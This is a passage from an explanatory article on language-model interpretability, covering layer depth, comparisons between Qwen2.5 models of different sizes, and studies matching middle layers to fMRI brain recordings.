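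The depth score, by contrast, rises only if later layers affect the computation at later tokens, so the upper layers can keep revising the next word at one position without raising it. The two quantities can be far apart in the same model. By Hu and colleagues' measures, layers in the base Qwen2.5 14B model began to strengthen existing content at 65 per cent of depth on AIME problems, but the lens's top five tokens first passed the overlap threshold at 96 per cent.

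Late layers might still build on one another at the positions of late-settling tokens, which would be a hierarchy within each position. The layer-skipping results for Llama 3.1 70B make this unlikely, because they cover the most sensitive of all the sampled tokens, including any that settled late. But those results come from a different model and word problems much easier than competition problems. Skipping late layers only at late-settling tokens in a reasoning model would be a more direct test.

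### Is a deep model a stretched shallow one?

Deeper models generally perform better. Csordás and colleagues found this among 132 models on a public leaderboard, even after accounting for other aspects of size. The extra layers might carry out further steps that a shallow model has no room for, or they might divide the same computation into smaller steps.

To distinguish these possibilities, they trained a linear map f from every layer m of Qwen2.5 1.5B to every layer l of Qwen2.5 14B and measured how much of the larger model's vector it missed:

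error = |h_14B(l) − f(h_1.5B(m))| / |h_14B(l)|

Layers at the same relative depth in the two models matched best, so layer 14 of the smaller model's 28 corresponded roughly to layer 24 of the larger model's 48. If the larger model had repeated the smaller one's computation and then gone further, its first 28 layers would have matched the smaller model's 28, and its last 20 would have been hard to predict from any of the smaller model's layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model mostly stretches out the same computation.

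This is evidence against extra steps at the top, but not against a hierarchy. Tenney and colleagues had already found a "stretching effect" in BERT, where grammar and meaning appeared at about the same relative depths in the 12-layer and 24-layer models. A hierarchy with a fixed number of levels can also stretch this way, with each level taking up more layers in the deeper model.

The maps can also miss new computation if it takes up only a small part of the vector. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the part of a concept's vector that had most of the influence on the model's answer held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. A map that got everything right except a part of that size would have an error of only about 0.25 (the square root of 0.065). Some loss is also inevitable because the smaller model's vectors are shorter. A stronger test would be to patch the mapped vector into the larger model and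 check whether the larger model still solves problems that the smaller one can't.

### Middle layers and brain recordings

Researchers also compare the layers of language models with recordings of brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) reviewed 25 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Of these, 22 used the same basic method, in which people and a model receive the same text and a linear regression learns to predict the activity at each point in the brain from one layer's vectors. The better the regression predicts new recordings, the better the layer matches the brain.

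Middle layers usually match brain activity best. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, tried to explain this with fMRI recordings of three people who each listened to 20 hours of podcasts. In OPT-1.3b, the match peaked at layer 17 of 24, the same layer where the tuned lens's error in predicting the next token began to fall sharply. This agrees with the mixed view, in which the model first builds a representation of the text and then converts it into a prediction. In Pythia-6.9B, the match peaked at layer 13 of 32 and the change was more gradual.

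The brain match also rose and fell with the intrinsic dimension of each layer's vectors, which is the number of values needed to describe how they vary locally. Points along a curved line have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if the line winds through a space with thousands of dimensions. Across layers, the correlation between the two was 0.85 to 0.96 in the four models tested. Cheng and Antonello take a high intrinsic dimension as a sign of many abstract features. The peaks in intrinsic dimension and brain match both developed during training and ended up at the same layer, so a layer's position alone can't explain them.

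But a regression can also fit better on a layer whose vectors vary in more ways, whatever those variations mean. A related problem affects comparisons between models of different sizes. One of the studies that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed compared trained models with untrained ones that had vectors of the same length. After this correction, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Layers within one model all have vectors of equal length, but their intrinsic dimensions can still differ.

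Another study in the review found that part of the match with the brain remains after accounting for how well a model predicts the next word. That supports Cheng and Antonello's claim that the middle layers match the brain because of what they represent about the text rather than how well they predict the next word. The finding doesn't show how the model arrived at that representation, because a layer that derives a sentence's meaning from its grammar could match the brain as well as one that assembles the same meaning from word associations.
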